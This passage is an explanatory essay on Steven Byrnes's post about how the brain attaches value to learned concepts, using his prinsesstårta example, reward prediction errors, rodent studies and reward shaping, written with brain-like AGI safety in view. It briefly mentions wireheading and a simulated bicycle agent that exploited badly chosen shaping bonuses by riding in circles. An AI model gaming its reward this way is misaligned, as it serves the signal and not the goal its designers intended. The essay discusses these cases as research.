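# Steven Byrnes's "Value loading in the human brain: a worked example"

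## The question the post asks and the model of the brain it starts from

"Value loading in the human brain: a worked example" is an August 2021 blog post by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. It is about how people come to want things. An adult may want to get out of debt and work towards that for years, but no baby has a concept of debt, and it is hard to see how genes could supply one. Something in the brain has to turn a newborn's few inborn reactions into wants of that kind. "Value loading" is the process by which a brain, or any other learning system, comes to have particular goals or desires.

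Byrnes answers in three steps. First, the brain builds a model of the world and of the person living in it over the years. Second, when an experience turns out well, a learning process he calls credit assignment marks something in the model as good. Third, a signal in the brain then rises whenever that thing starts to seem more likely, and this pushes the person to bring it about, if necessary by planning weeks ahead.

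Debt is a messy example, so Byrnes uses cake instead. He says, jokingly calling the story hypothetical, that he ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, a couple of years before writing, found it delicious, and has wanted another ever since. The desire is minor and competes with his others, but he would still make elaborate plans to satisfy it, such as dropping hints to his family in blog posts when his birthday is near. In a later version, he added that he chose a food example because the inborn circuits behind it are unusually simple to trace. He contrasts it with his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror, for which nobody can name the circuits. Cake is therefore close to the easiest case available, and the explanation may not extend as easily to ambition or kindness.

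### Why Byrnes wrote it

Byrnes asks this question because he thinks researchers may someday build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, using learning and decision algorithms that resemble the brain's. He calls this brain-like AGI and notes that many people in neuroscience and AI are already trying to build it. If they succeed, people will need to know whether they can shape what the system tries to do, and how. Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else knows. He offers the way humans acquire their goals as one piece of evidence, and apart from a playful aside, the 2021 post makes no proposals for AGI design.

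He means learning within a single lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the source code that programmers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. Evolution's only counterpart is then the engineers. He rejects a comparison common in AI safety, that evolution was an automated search that found the human brain, so an automated search over neural networks might find an AGI. His reasons are partly historical. People who wanted flying machines studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of random body plans, and people likewise invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He also argues that automated search works best on things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a human to design, such as a program that recognises trucks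 in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run, and he thinks they rest on fairly simple principles.

If he is right, growing up is the human counterpart of training an AGI, and one man's acquired taste for a cake is reasonable evidence about AI. If he is wrong, that evidence is much less relevant to AI. If large language models turn out to be enough for AGI, his model could still be right about brains, but it would have little bearing on AI safety, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes.

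Byrnes posted the piece on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where AI safety researchers publish and debate their work. In March 2022 he added a note sending readers to a revised version, the seventh post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He last updated that version in January 2026.

### Two subsystems

The 2021 post assumes a model of the brain that Byrnes calls his best current understanding, and he warns that he could well be wrong or have missed something important. The model sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch. The parts that do, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, make up over 90% of the brain by volume, and he later named them the learning subsystem. Like a neural network whose settings start out random, they produce outputs that are useless to the animal at birth and gradually become useful with experience. The rest,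 mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes fix most of it in advance, and it holds the inborn reactions and drives.

The Asterisk essay describes the theory behind this division as "far from validated in its details" but argues that neuroscience supports it. One piece of evidence is a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed, species-specific instructions in those regions and left the cortex as general-purpose learning machinery. The finding is weaker evidence that the cortex starts out blank, because a brain with inborn knowledge in its cortex could also have an intricate brainstem.

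Researchers disagree about whether the cortex starts out blank. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes the camps in what he calls a caricature. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as likely allies. He places the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum on the other side, along with most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind comes with specialised inborn modules.

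A reader put a version of the objection to Byrnes in the comments on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. Newborn Virginia opossums, after less than two weeks of gestation, climb into their mother's pouch and latch onto a teat. The reader doubted both that they could have learned this and that a brainstem could manage it alone. Byrnes replied with a 1982 study of infant rats that appeared to suckle normally after experimenters had removed their cortex. He called this only suggestive, because the cortex is just part of the learning subsystem. His other reply seems stronger. Even if genes give some learned circuits a head start, he argued, almost all the information in the adult network would still come from learning, and the rest of his argument would survive. It is hard to dispute, at least for prinsesstårta, that the information comes almost entirely from learning.

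### How a thought gets its verdict

Decisions in the model start with the plan proposer, the learned part that produces thoughts. A plan is a thought about doing something. In 2021 Byrnes located the plan proposer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Fragments of thoughts compete briefly, the striatum weakens the less promising ones, and the activity settles into one complete thought. Complete thoughts come one at a time, because each is a pattern of activity spread over most of the cortex and two of them would need the same neurons. Somebody deciding between the gym and the café therefore thinks of the gym, then of the café, and the brain compares the two. Byrnes points out that rats may do the same, since recordings from the hippocampus suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines first one route and then the other.

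Next, the plan assessors grade the thought. Each plan assessor is a learned predictor that estimates how far the current thought will lead to one particular bodily reaction or reward. One might predict salivation, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, another how much salt the person will eat. Byrnes guessed in 2021 that there are dozens to hundreds of them and has since raised his guess to hundreds or thousands. Together, all their outputs for the current thought form the scorecard.

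The scorecard goes to the steering subsystem, which combines it with information about the state of the body. A plan that involves eating gains points if the person is hungry and loses them if the person is overfull. The steering subsystem then sends an overall verdict, good or bad, back to the plan proposer as a dopamine signal. A bad verdict suppresses the thought at once, while a good one strengthens it until it can begin to direct the muscles.

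This description leaves out a subtraction. One of the plan assessors predicts the verdict itself, and the dopamine signal carries the difference between the two, called the reward prediction error (RPE):

RPE = reward received − reward predicted

To use invented numbers, suppose the thought of going to the gym has been earning a reward of 5, so the prediction is also 5. The thought of the café then earns 3. The RPE is 3 − 5 = −2, so the brain drops the café and returns to the gym. If the café had earned 8, the RPE would have been +3 and the brain would have kept the new thought. In effect, the sign of the RPE shows whether the latest thought is better or worse than the one before it. This is why Byrnes can describe the signal in his third step as tracking the rate of change in how likely the good thing looks.

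Both learned parts improve with practice, but by different methods. The plan assessors use supervised learning, in which the correction contains the right answer. Suppose a plan scores high for "will involve eating lots of food", but the person carries it out and no food appears. The steering subsystem detects the mismatch and sends a signal that adjusts that assessor. The plan proposer uses reinforcement learning, which provides only a score for how well things went. This is slower, because the learner has to find out by trial and error what would have gone better, but often there is no alternative. Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician whose proof has just failed. Nothing in the brain or outside it contains the proof they should have produced instead.

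Byrnes renamed most of these parts for the 2022 series, and in 2024 he largely replaced "reward" with "valence".

| 2021 post | Later series | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Steering Subsystem | Holds inborn reactions; issues the verdict on each thought |
| Parts that learn from scratch | Learning Subsystem | Contains everything the brain learns in this way, including the next two rows |
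| Plan proposer | Thought Generator | Produces thoughts and plans |
| Plan assessors | Thought Assessors | Predict the reactions and reward a thought will lead to |
| Reward | Valence | The overall good-or-bad verdict on the current thought |

### A world-model without labels

The plan proposer can only propose plans it has the concepts for, and an infant has none. Building them is the first of Byrnes's three steps. Every fraction of a second, the cortex predicts the next sensory input, and it adjusts when the prediction fails. Byrnes gives the example of opening a closet door and immediately noticing that someone has oiled the hinge. Nobody consciously expects a squeak, but the brain must have predicted one, or its absence would go unnoticed. Over years, these adjustments build a world-model, a huge web of learned patterns and patterns among those patterns. Some of them correspond to things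 like grass, standing up, or slices of prinsesstårta. Every thought a person can have is some arrangement of this web, which keeps changing as the person learns.

Of the three steps, this one owes the least to Byrnes. CompCogNeuro's *Predictive learning*, a page on a computational neuroscience site, traces the idea that brains learn from their failed predictions to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1867 and follows it through many modern models. Byrnes disagrees with those who explain everything the brain does as prediction. Observing what happens is enough to correct a false prediction, but not a bad choice. If I predict that I will sing and then sing, my prediction was right, and the same is true if I predict that I will dance and then dance. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so a brain that learned only by prediction would understand a great deal but have no reason to do one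 thing rather than another.

The preference has to come from somewhere else, and Byrnes says it comes from the steering subsystem, for noble desires as much as for hunger. He supports this partly by comparison with MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by pursuing reward. If its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, he argues, it would make random moves forever and would certainly not start pursuing justice. This shows that the learning algorithm needs a source of value, but not that the human source lies wholly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. For that claim he relies on experiments in rodents, where researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that drive parenting and sociability as well as aggression.

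So the wants come from one subsystem and the concepts from the other, which creates an engineering problem because the entries in the world-model have no labels. Entry 3,000,007 might stand for entry 412 followed by entry 90,155, and nothing about it would indicate "cake". In an earlier post, *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes explains that an inborn instinct to seek prinsesstårta would need a connection from the neurons that represent prinsesstårta to the circuits that issue reward. But those neurons have no predetermined location, and in the brain of someone who has never heard of the cake they represent something else. Genes can build a crude detector for dark scuttling shapes into the midbrain, but they can't attach anything directly to the concept "spider", which the cortex forms from experience.

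The Asterisk essay treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the puzzle of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. Its example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The steering subsystem helps produce the shame, but it contains nothing that represents a scientist or admiration.

Byrnes solves this problem with the scorecard. Genes cannot specify in advance which concepts a person will form, but they can specify reactions such as salivation, cortisol release and goosebumps, so the scorecard lists those. The steering subsystem receives the same fixed list of quantities for every thought, even one built from new concepts, and can apply inborn rules to them. This works only if the plan assessors have learned which patterns in the unlabelled web go with which reactions. For example, Byrnes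 had a concept of himself eating prinsesstårta before he first tasted it, but his plan assessors predicted little from it.

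## How one bite of cake attaches value to a learned concept

A couple of seconds before Byrnes tastes his first bite of prinsesstårta, his plan assessors predict that the cake will be mildly pleasant. In his model, sensory signals generally split in two. When he tastes the cake, one copy of the signal from his taste buds goes to the insula, a part of the cortex, where it feeds the world-model. The other goes to the medulla, at the base of the brainstem, where fixed circuits combine the taste with the feel of the cake and the state of the body. These circuits trigger salivation, the release of certain hormones, and changes in heart rate and blood pressure.

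These reactions are much stronger than the plan assessors predicted, so the steering subsystem corrects the assessors. Because the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active during the bite, the assessors predict a strong reaction whenever that concept becomes active again. Credit assignment has linked the learned concept to a reaction that genes had tied to certain tastes.

Before tasting the cake, Byrnes would have said, and believed, that it would be really good. He calls this an intellectual expectation. It belongs to the world-model, and a friend's recommendation could produce it. A visceral expectation is what the plan assessors predict, and experience trains them. The cake could therefore surprise him even though he already believed it was delicious.

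He also claims that people have very little voluntary control over their plan assessors. They can choose what to think about, which is how some people cry on demand, but nobody can decide to salivate at a tax form. Byrnes thinks there is a good evolutionary reason for this. An animal that could set its own predictions could give any thought a high score, and might starve while enjoying the idea of food. AI researchers call this wireheading, which means producing the reward signal without the thing it is supposed to track. The argument is a reason to expect such a design rather than direct evidence of it, though everyday experience seems to support his claim.

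### One correction in numbers

Byrnes gives no equation for credit assignment, saying only that it is something like backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, but probably not literally backpropagation. The delta rule, which is much simpler, is enough to illustrate what a correction does. Neither the rule nor the numbers here come from Byrnes.

Take a single assessor, the one for salivation. Let x be how active the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" is, and w the strength of its link to the assessor, so that the assessor predicts wx. Let y be the salivation that actually follows, and a the learning rate. After each bite:

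w becomes w + a(y − wx)x

Suppose x = 1, the learning rate a = 0.5, y = 0.9, and w starts at 0.2. The first bite produces an error of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and half of that is added to w, which rises to 0.55. On the second bite the error is only 0.35, and w rises to 0.725. Each bite closes half of the remaining gap, so the first bite changes w the most. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first bite would raise w by only 0.007. Byrnes's story, in which one slice leaves a lasting desire, therefore needs fast learning.

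The rule also shows how credit can go to the wrong concept. Suppose the cake came on a blue plate, and "blue plate" and "eating prinsesstårta" each start with a link of 0.1. Both are fully active, so the prediction is again 0.2 and the error 0.7. Both links rise by 0.35, to 0.45. The plate didn't cause the salivation, but the thought of it now predicts a good deal of it. Seeing an empty blue plate would lower its link to 0.225, and further empty plates would lower it more. If every slice he ever ate came on that plate and he never saw it otherwise, nothing would correct the mistake. Byrnes compares such errors to superstitions, and in his later work he also treats them as a risk for AGI.

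Animals seem to learn from errors in roughly this way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food, and experimenters then present the tone and a light together before the food, the animal learns less about the light. The delta rule predicts this because the tone already predicts the food, so there is little error to drive learning about the light. Other error-driven rules would predict blocking too, so it doesn't show that the brain uses this exact rule.

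### How much of this is inborn

Byrnes's account depends on reactions to taste that are present before any learning. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, a paper on how animals come to reject foods, describes such reflexes. Tastes in the mouth trigger stereotyped movements, such as licking and swallowing for good tastes and gaping for bad ones, and animals reject bitter plant compounds they have never encountered before. Learning about a food's effects can later change these responses, which also fits the model. But inborn reflexes could involve the cortex. The infant rats that suckled after losing their cortex are better evidence on that point, though only suggestive.

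Taste reactions probably depend on more than the brainstem. In *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration*, researchers gave rats lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and infused sugar solution into their mouths at intervals over 45 minutes. Healthy rats switched from accepting the sugar to rejecting it as the drug took effect. Rats with a damaged insula switched later. So the cortex seems to help the brain combine taste with the state of the body more quickly, a job that the 2021 post gives to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes now suspects that some assessors related to nausea are in the insula, which would make his model consistent with the result.

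The inborn part may also be smaller than one would guess. Burton and Balleine cite a 2002 study by Mark Changizi and colleagues, who found that hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. Rats are apparently born knowing how to swallow but have to learn that food is what they need when they are hungry.

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that cell types are concentrated in the hypothalamus and brainstem because the brain's two subsystems grow in different ways. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus contain enormous numbers of neurons but reuse largely the same cell types, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. The hypothalamus and brainstem grow by adding new types, because each inborn behaviour needs its own circuit.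 Swallowing, for example, requires the medulla to fire dozens of head muscles in the right order while keeping track of breathing and of what is in the mouth and stomach.

The underlying counts look reliable. One source, cited in the Asterisk essay, is *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), a study that Chen and Macosko worked on. A different group, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), imaged about 10 million cells for *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* and sorted the neurons into more than 5,000 clusters. They also found less diversity in the cortex, hippocampus and striatum. But they put the pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain, in the less diverse group, while Chen and Macosko count it as part of the steering subsystem, so the border between the two subsystems isn't settled.

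Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem idea and for help with the writing, so their interpretation of the data shouldn't count as separate confirmation of his view. A count of cell types also cannot show what the cells do. The stimulation experiments they cite are more useful for that, because they found that activating particular groups of cells in these regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea in rodents. None of this work traces the circuits that respond to cake.

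### Why one score is not enough

Byrnes explains why the brain needs more than a single assessor for "this will be good" by imagining that he feels sick on the day he has to order a cake for next week's party. If the steering subsystem received only one score, learned on days when he felt fine, that score would be high for calling the bakery, and the subsystem could not detect that the plan involved food. A separate assessor for "will lead to eating" provides that information, so the steering subsystem can lower the plan's score because of his nausea, just as it does when he is overfull. He may still place the order, because the thought of regretting a missed deadline has its own score.

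Evidence for this arrangement comes from an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They tested 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats kept away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

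The experimenters then injected drugs that made the rats' bodies react as if they badly needed salt. The next day they brought out the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, although that salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other two levers did not rise, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable. After their salt levels had recovered, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

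If a rat's interest in the lever depended only on how past encounters had turned out, it should have stayed away until it tasted the salt again and found that it was now pleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the state of the body changes the value of a cue on the spot:

value = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value the rat has learned for the cue, V is the value of what it expects next, γ discounts that later value, and κ represents the current bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. Under salt deprivation κ becomes large enough to turn a negative total positive. But something must also restrict the boost to the salt lever, and for this Robinson and Berridge rely on the rat's memory that the lever means saltiness. Byrnes's assessors would supply that link. In his account, an assessor predicts "strong salt is coming"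 both before and after the injection, and only the steering subsystem's response to the prediction changes.

Other studies suggest that bodily state does reach the circuits he has in mind, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a need for salt changes how the hindbrain responds to its taste, but it also changes responses in the striatum. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to salt according to how much of it the animal needs. It also found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, left salt appetite unchanged. That result is awkward for a model in which a dopamine signal conveys the value judgment, unless the signal acts outside the nucleus accumbens.

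In *Reward signalling in brainstem nuclei under fluctuating blood glucose*, Morville, Madsen and colleagues (2021) scanned five volunteers as they received sips of water or glucose. The researchers expected reward prediction errors to shrink as blood sugar recovered, but in one brainstem region the signal for better-than-expected outcomes grew. Bodily state affected the signal, but five people are too few to establish much about how.

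Byrnes has also proposed another explanation of the salt result. The rats may have been slightly short of salt occasionally while growing up, and their feed must have tasted faintly salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they need it and applied that to a much saltier solution. He doesn't think this happened, but says it would be worth checking.

### Rats that have to taste first

Unlike Robinson and Berridge's rats, a hungry animal often doesn't know at once which plans suit its hunger, as another line of experiments shows, mostly by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. Then they made the rats thirsty instead and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water should now have been the better choice, but the rats didn't favor the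 action that had produced it unless they had previously drunk it while thirsty. Psychologists call learning from such experience incentive learning.

Incentive learning also occurs when animals go from fullness to hunger. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. When he later tested some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others, but rats that had already tried the food while hungry did change their behaviour. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice too, though the groups had 5 and 11 animals and some results were of borderline statistical significance.

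The salt rats behaved as if they knew something they had never experienced, but the thirsty rats did not. Burton and Balleine attribute this difference to the kind of learning involved. In their view, a cue that predicts food connects directly to the brain's motivational systems, whereas an animal has to learn the value of an action's outcome by consuming it.

Byrnes offers a different explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a 2024 post that replaced his earlier *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he now says contains "lots of mistakes and confusions". He thinks the delay before the reward explains the difference. In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived the instant the lever withdrew. In the incentive learning experiment, a thirsty rat had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before it could drink. He argues that predictions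 of bodily reactions such as salivation fade over even a few seconds or a few intervening steps. At the lever, the steering subsystem therefore receives no prediction that a drink is coming, so its inborn rule about thirst has no input.

His best evidence comes from the 1992 study, in which Balleine noticed that rats trained hungry and tested full still pressed the lever frequently but did not go on to the food behind the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but visited the food often. The same animals, with the same food and in the same bodily state, adjusted the step next to the food but not the earlier one. A follow-up in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters more for distant consequences than for immediate ones. The result doesn't rule out Burton and Balleine's account, because they could still answer that approaching food is a reaction to a cue, whereas pressing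 a lever is an action.

In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, an apparent counterexample, salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more even though the salt water was a walk away. But rats whose lever had opened the door to plain water pressed as much as rats whose lever had opened the door to salt water. Byrnes concludes that the cage, where salt had always been close by, made the rats expect salt and put them in the mood to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to press.

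Dickinson gave a human example from his holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls. When he put a piece in his mouth, he gagged. His brain had linked the sickness to the watermelon instead of the wine, a clear case of misplaced credit. Byrnes is interested in how late the bodily prediction arrived, since the idea of watermelon was still appealing and the nausea appeared only when the fruit was in front of him.

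### What Byrnes changed in 2024

Byrnes thinks valence, the brain's overall judgment of how good or bad a thought is, made the distant watermelon attractive. He argues that predictions of valence carry across long delays and many steps, while the hundreds of bodily predictions mostly don't. He imagines somebody whose crush will go out with them once they have a proper job. Two months later they are spell-checking a cover letter. The task seems worth doing because it has taken on some of the appeal of the romance, but their heart isn't racing. He also argues from anatomy that the valence assessor may take up a fifth of the relevant part of a rodent's brain, while the assessors for all the bodily predictions together may take up only a small area.

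Blocking gives some independent support for such a general signal. In one experiment that Burton and Balleine describe, rats first learned that a cue predicted water. Experimenters then presented that cue and a new one together, paired with food, and the rats learned less about the new cue, as if the first cue had already told them that something good was coming. Other experiments found that cues for food compete more strongly with each other than with cues for drink, depending on what the animal lacks, so the specific predictions also matter.

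Byrnes revised the cake example in July 2024. In the 2021 version, a whole group of predicted reactions drove the plan, and he used "feel-good hormones" as shorthand for all of them. In the revised version, long-term planning relies mainly on valence, and most of the other assessors matter only in the seconds before the bite. He admits that he hadn't appreciated this when he wrote the original.

He makes the claim more firmly for rats than for people, and the human evidence is thin. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that people who have eaten their fill of a food stop working for it at the first opportunity. But they have already tasted the food in the new state by eating until they were full, so the finding doesn't show that humans can do without incentive learning. In January 2026 Byrnes conceded that he had oversimplified. After gagging on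 the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the idea of it, so at least some bodily predictions in humans must extend more than a few seconds ahead. The nausea example therefore holds only in a weaker form. Phoning the bakery while sick feels slightly disgusting, but the valence of having the cake next week can be enough to get the call made.

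## How the learned value turns into a plan

Credit assignment explains why the cake attracts Byrnes once it is on his fork, but not how he gets to the bakery. To get him there, his prediction about a bite has to influence thoughts he has days earlier, which may hardly involve cake.

### A ladder of thoughts

Byrnes (2021) proposes that thoughts match the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" to different degrees. An idle thought about the cake matches it slightly, a far-fetched plan for getting some is a better match, and a plausible plan is better still. The match is almost complete when a forkful is on its way to the mouth. He suggests trying this with a very salty cracker and noticing that you salivate more with each thought, or with asking out a crush and noticing your heart rate.

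Byrnes also compares the match to a probability, though he asks readers not to take the comparison too literally. Suppose somebody is sure of one thing, which might lead to a second, which might lead to a third, which might lead to cake. If each of those three links had a 30% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance of cake would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The plan would be far-fetched but not impossible.

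For simplicity, Byrnes treats "will lead to feel-good hormones" as the only entry on the scorecard, so a thought that scores higher on it is more rewarding. The scores below are invented. The RPE is the new score minus the old one, as in the gym and café examples.

| Thought | Score | RPE on arriving from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Idle musing about the cake | 1 | |
| Far-fetched plan to get some | 2 | +1 |
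| Plausible plan | 5 | +3 |
| Decision to carry it out | 7 | +2 |
| Fork at the mouth | 10 | +3 |

Each thought that brings the person closer to eating the cake gives a positive reward prediction error (RPE), so the brain keeps it. If the person has a plausible plan and slips back into idle musing, the RPE is 1 − 5 = −4, so the brain drops the musing and the plan comes back. Byrnes calls this a ratchet. The plan proposer generates candidate plans using whatever the person knows about bakeries and birthdays, and the ratchet keeps the ones that help them get the cake.

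Byrnes thinks this explains much of how people pursue goals and revise their plans. If the bakery is closed, the plan's score might fall from 5 to 2, and the negative reward prediction error allows another plan to replace it. If there is no way to get the cake, idly musing about it may be the highest-scoring thought available, which would explain why people pine for things they can't have.

The changes around any loop cancel out. Going from musing to a plausible plan gives +1 and +3, and going back gives −4, so a brain that added up these signals would gain nothing by getting excited about the same plan over and over.

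### The comparison with reward shaping

Byrnes calls this step "planning towards goals via reward-shaping". In reinforcement learning, programmers use reward shaping to guide a learner towards a distant goal by adding bonuses along the way. Badly chosen bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

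Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever without reaching the goal.

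The slides explain a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the bonus for moving from s to a new state s′ at:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, γ is 1 and the bonus is the rise in potential. The bicycle gains 3 points for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back. These cancel, so it ends the round trip 2 points down, as it would without any bonuses.

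Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. The bonuses lower the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make the wrong behaviour optimal in some task.

The scores in the cake example behave like potentials with γ = 1, so the loops cancel. One test task in the 1999 paper looks a bit like a plan. The learner had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag.

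But the theorem doesn't show that the ratchet leads to good plans. It applies to learners that maximise their total reward over time, whereas the ratchet responds to one change at a time. It also assumes the potentials are fixed, while the brain's scores shift with learning and with bodily states such as nausea.

Shaping bonuses, unlike the cake scores, are also dispensable. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The task's own reward still defines the goal. In Byrnes's account, by contrast, the person would have no reason to plan for the cake if the assessors gave it no score.

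### Why the next step can be enough

Byrnes says the plan proposer's job in the 2021 model is more like getting the highest RPE "right now" rather than maximising the sum of future rewards. This can still produce foresight because a plausible plan scores 5 based on what it is likely to lead to, so the proposer can respond to the future without calculating it. Klassen makes a related point about shaping, that learning would be easy if the potential of each state equalled the best total reward obtainable from there, because the learner would only have to look one move ahead.

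In a post on dopamine earlier that summer, Byrnes had argued that people are bad at adding up reward over time. He cited the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. His example was a restaurant with excellent food at the end of a frightening drive. After a few visits, the thought of going there triggers predictions of both the fear and the meal, and the steering subsystem weighs them together.

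Looking only one step ahead can make the brain reject a good plan because the first thought in it is unappealing. Suppose somebody plans to buy a mediocre cake, which is worth 5. Baking one would be worth 8, but the first thought in that plan is "check whether there is any flour", worth 3. The RPE is −2, so the brain drops the idea before considering the rest of the plan. If the proposer generated the whole baking plan as a single thought, the RPE would be +3. The ratchet therefore needs a proposer that can generate fairly large parts of a plan as single thoughts, and Byrnes leaves open how it does that.

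### The revised account

In the later version of the post, the brain instead keeps and strengthens thoughts with positive valence and discards those with negative valence. During planning, the steering subsystem usually adopts the valence assessor's guess, but it can override the guess when it has better information, such as when the cake is in the mouth.

Byrnes also explains more fully how early thoughts get their value. He relies on temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s. It corrects the value of each thought using the thought that comes next:

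error = reward now + value of the current thought − value of the previous thought

A thought that often comes just before a valuable one gradually becomes valuable itself. To use the ladder's invented scores again, suppose the fork at the mouth is worth 10, and 7 in 10 decisions to get cake lead to it while the rest come to nothing. A decision is then worth 7 on average. If 5 in 7 plausible plans lead to a decision, a plausible plan is worth 5. If 2 in 5 far-fetched plans become plausible, a far-fetched plan is worth 2, and if half of all idle musings lead to a far-fetched plan, musing is worth 1. The earlier thoughts score lower because they lead to cake less often.

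A person doesn't have to learn this separately for every desire. Byrnes thinks the assessors learn very early in life that idle thoughts tend to come before plans, and plans before the real thing. As soon as prinsesstårta seems good, the idle thoughts and plans that lead to it seem good too.

The steps of the ladder now differ in what Byrnes calls "real-ness" rather than in degree of match. He has no strong opinion about what real-ness is in the brain. Part of it is probably how strongly the cake concept is active, but he expects other indicators to matter too. He is vague partly on purpose, because he would rather nobody worked out the details of the cortical world-model until AI safety has made much more progress.

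Unlike the old rule, the new one doesn't discourage moving from a better thought to a worse one. Slipping from a plausible plan at 5 back to musing at 1 gave an RPE of −4 under the old rule. Under the new rule, the brain keeps any thought with positive valence, which includes all five in the example, so nothing in the rule prevents someone from daydreaming indefinitely. Progressing from musing to a plan requires a separate tendency towards thoughts with higher valence. Byrnes says there is one, since a better thought tends to persist at the expense of a worse one, but he leaves "mechanistic details" aside.

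Elsewhere in the series, he suggests that the comparison of successive thoughts is a distant descendant of a mechanism like the one that steers swimming bacteria. A bacterium swims in a straight line and occasionally turns in a random direction. It turns less often when its surroundings are improving and more often when they are getting worse, so on average it ends up somewhere better. If he is right, the brain still responds to whether things are improving, much as it did in the 2021 version.

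Byrnes cites *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that people compare thoughts one after another. Its computer model also has one part that proposes a plan and others that predict and evaluate the results, and it considers plans one at a time. The model shows that such a system can be built from plausible brain parts. It is less useful as independent support, because Randall O'Reilly co-wrote the paper and his earlier work on dopamine heavily influenced Byrnes's.

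### Daydreams and errands

A reader, Eli Tyre, raised the most damaging objection to the original version. Vividly imagining a mouthful of prinsesstårta surely activates the concept of eating it more than looking up a cash machine on a map does, even if the cash will buy eggs and milk for the cake. Yet looking at the map is more likely to lead to cake. If the fantasy scored 8 and the map 2, switching to the map would give an RPE of −6, and the ratchet would keep the person fantasizing.

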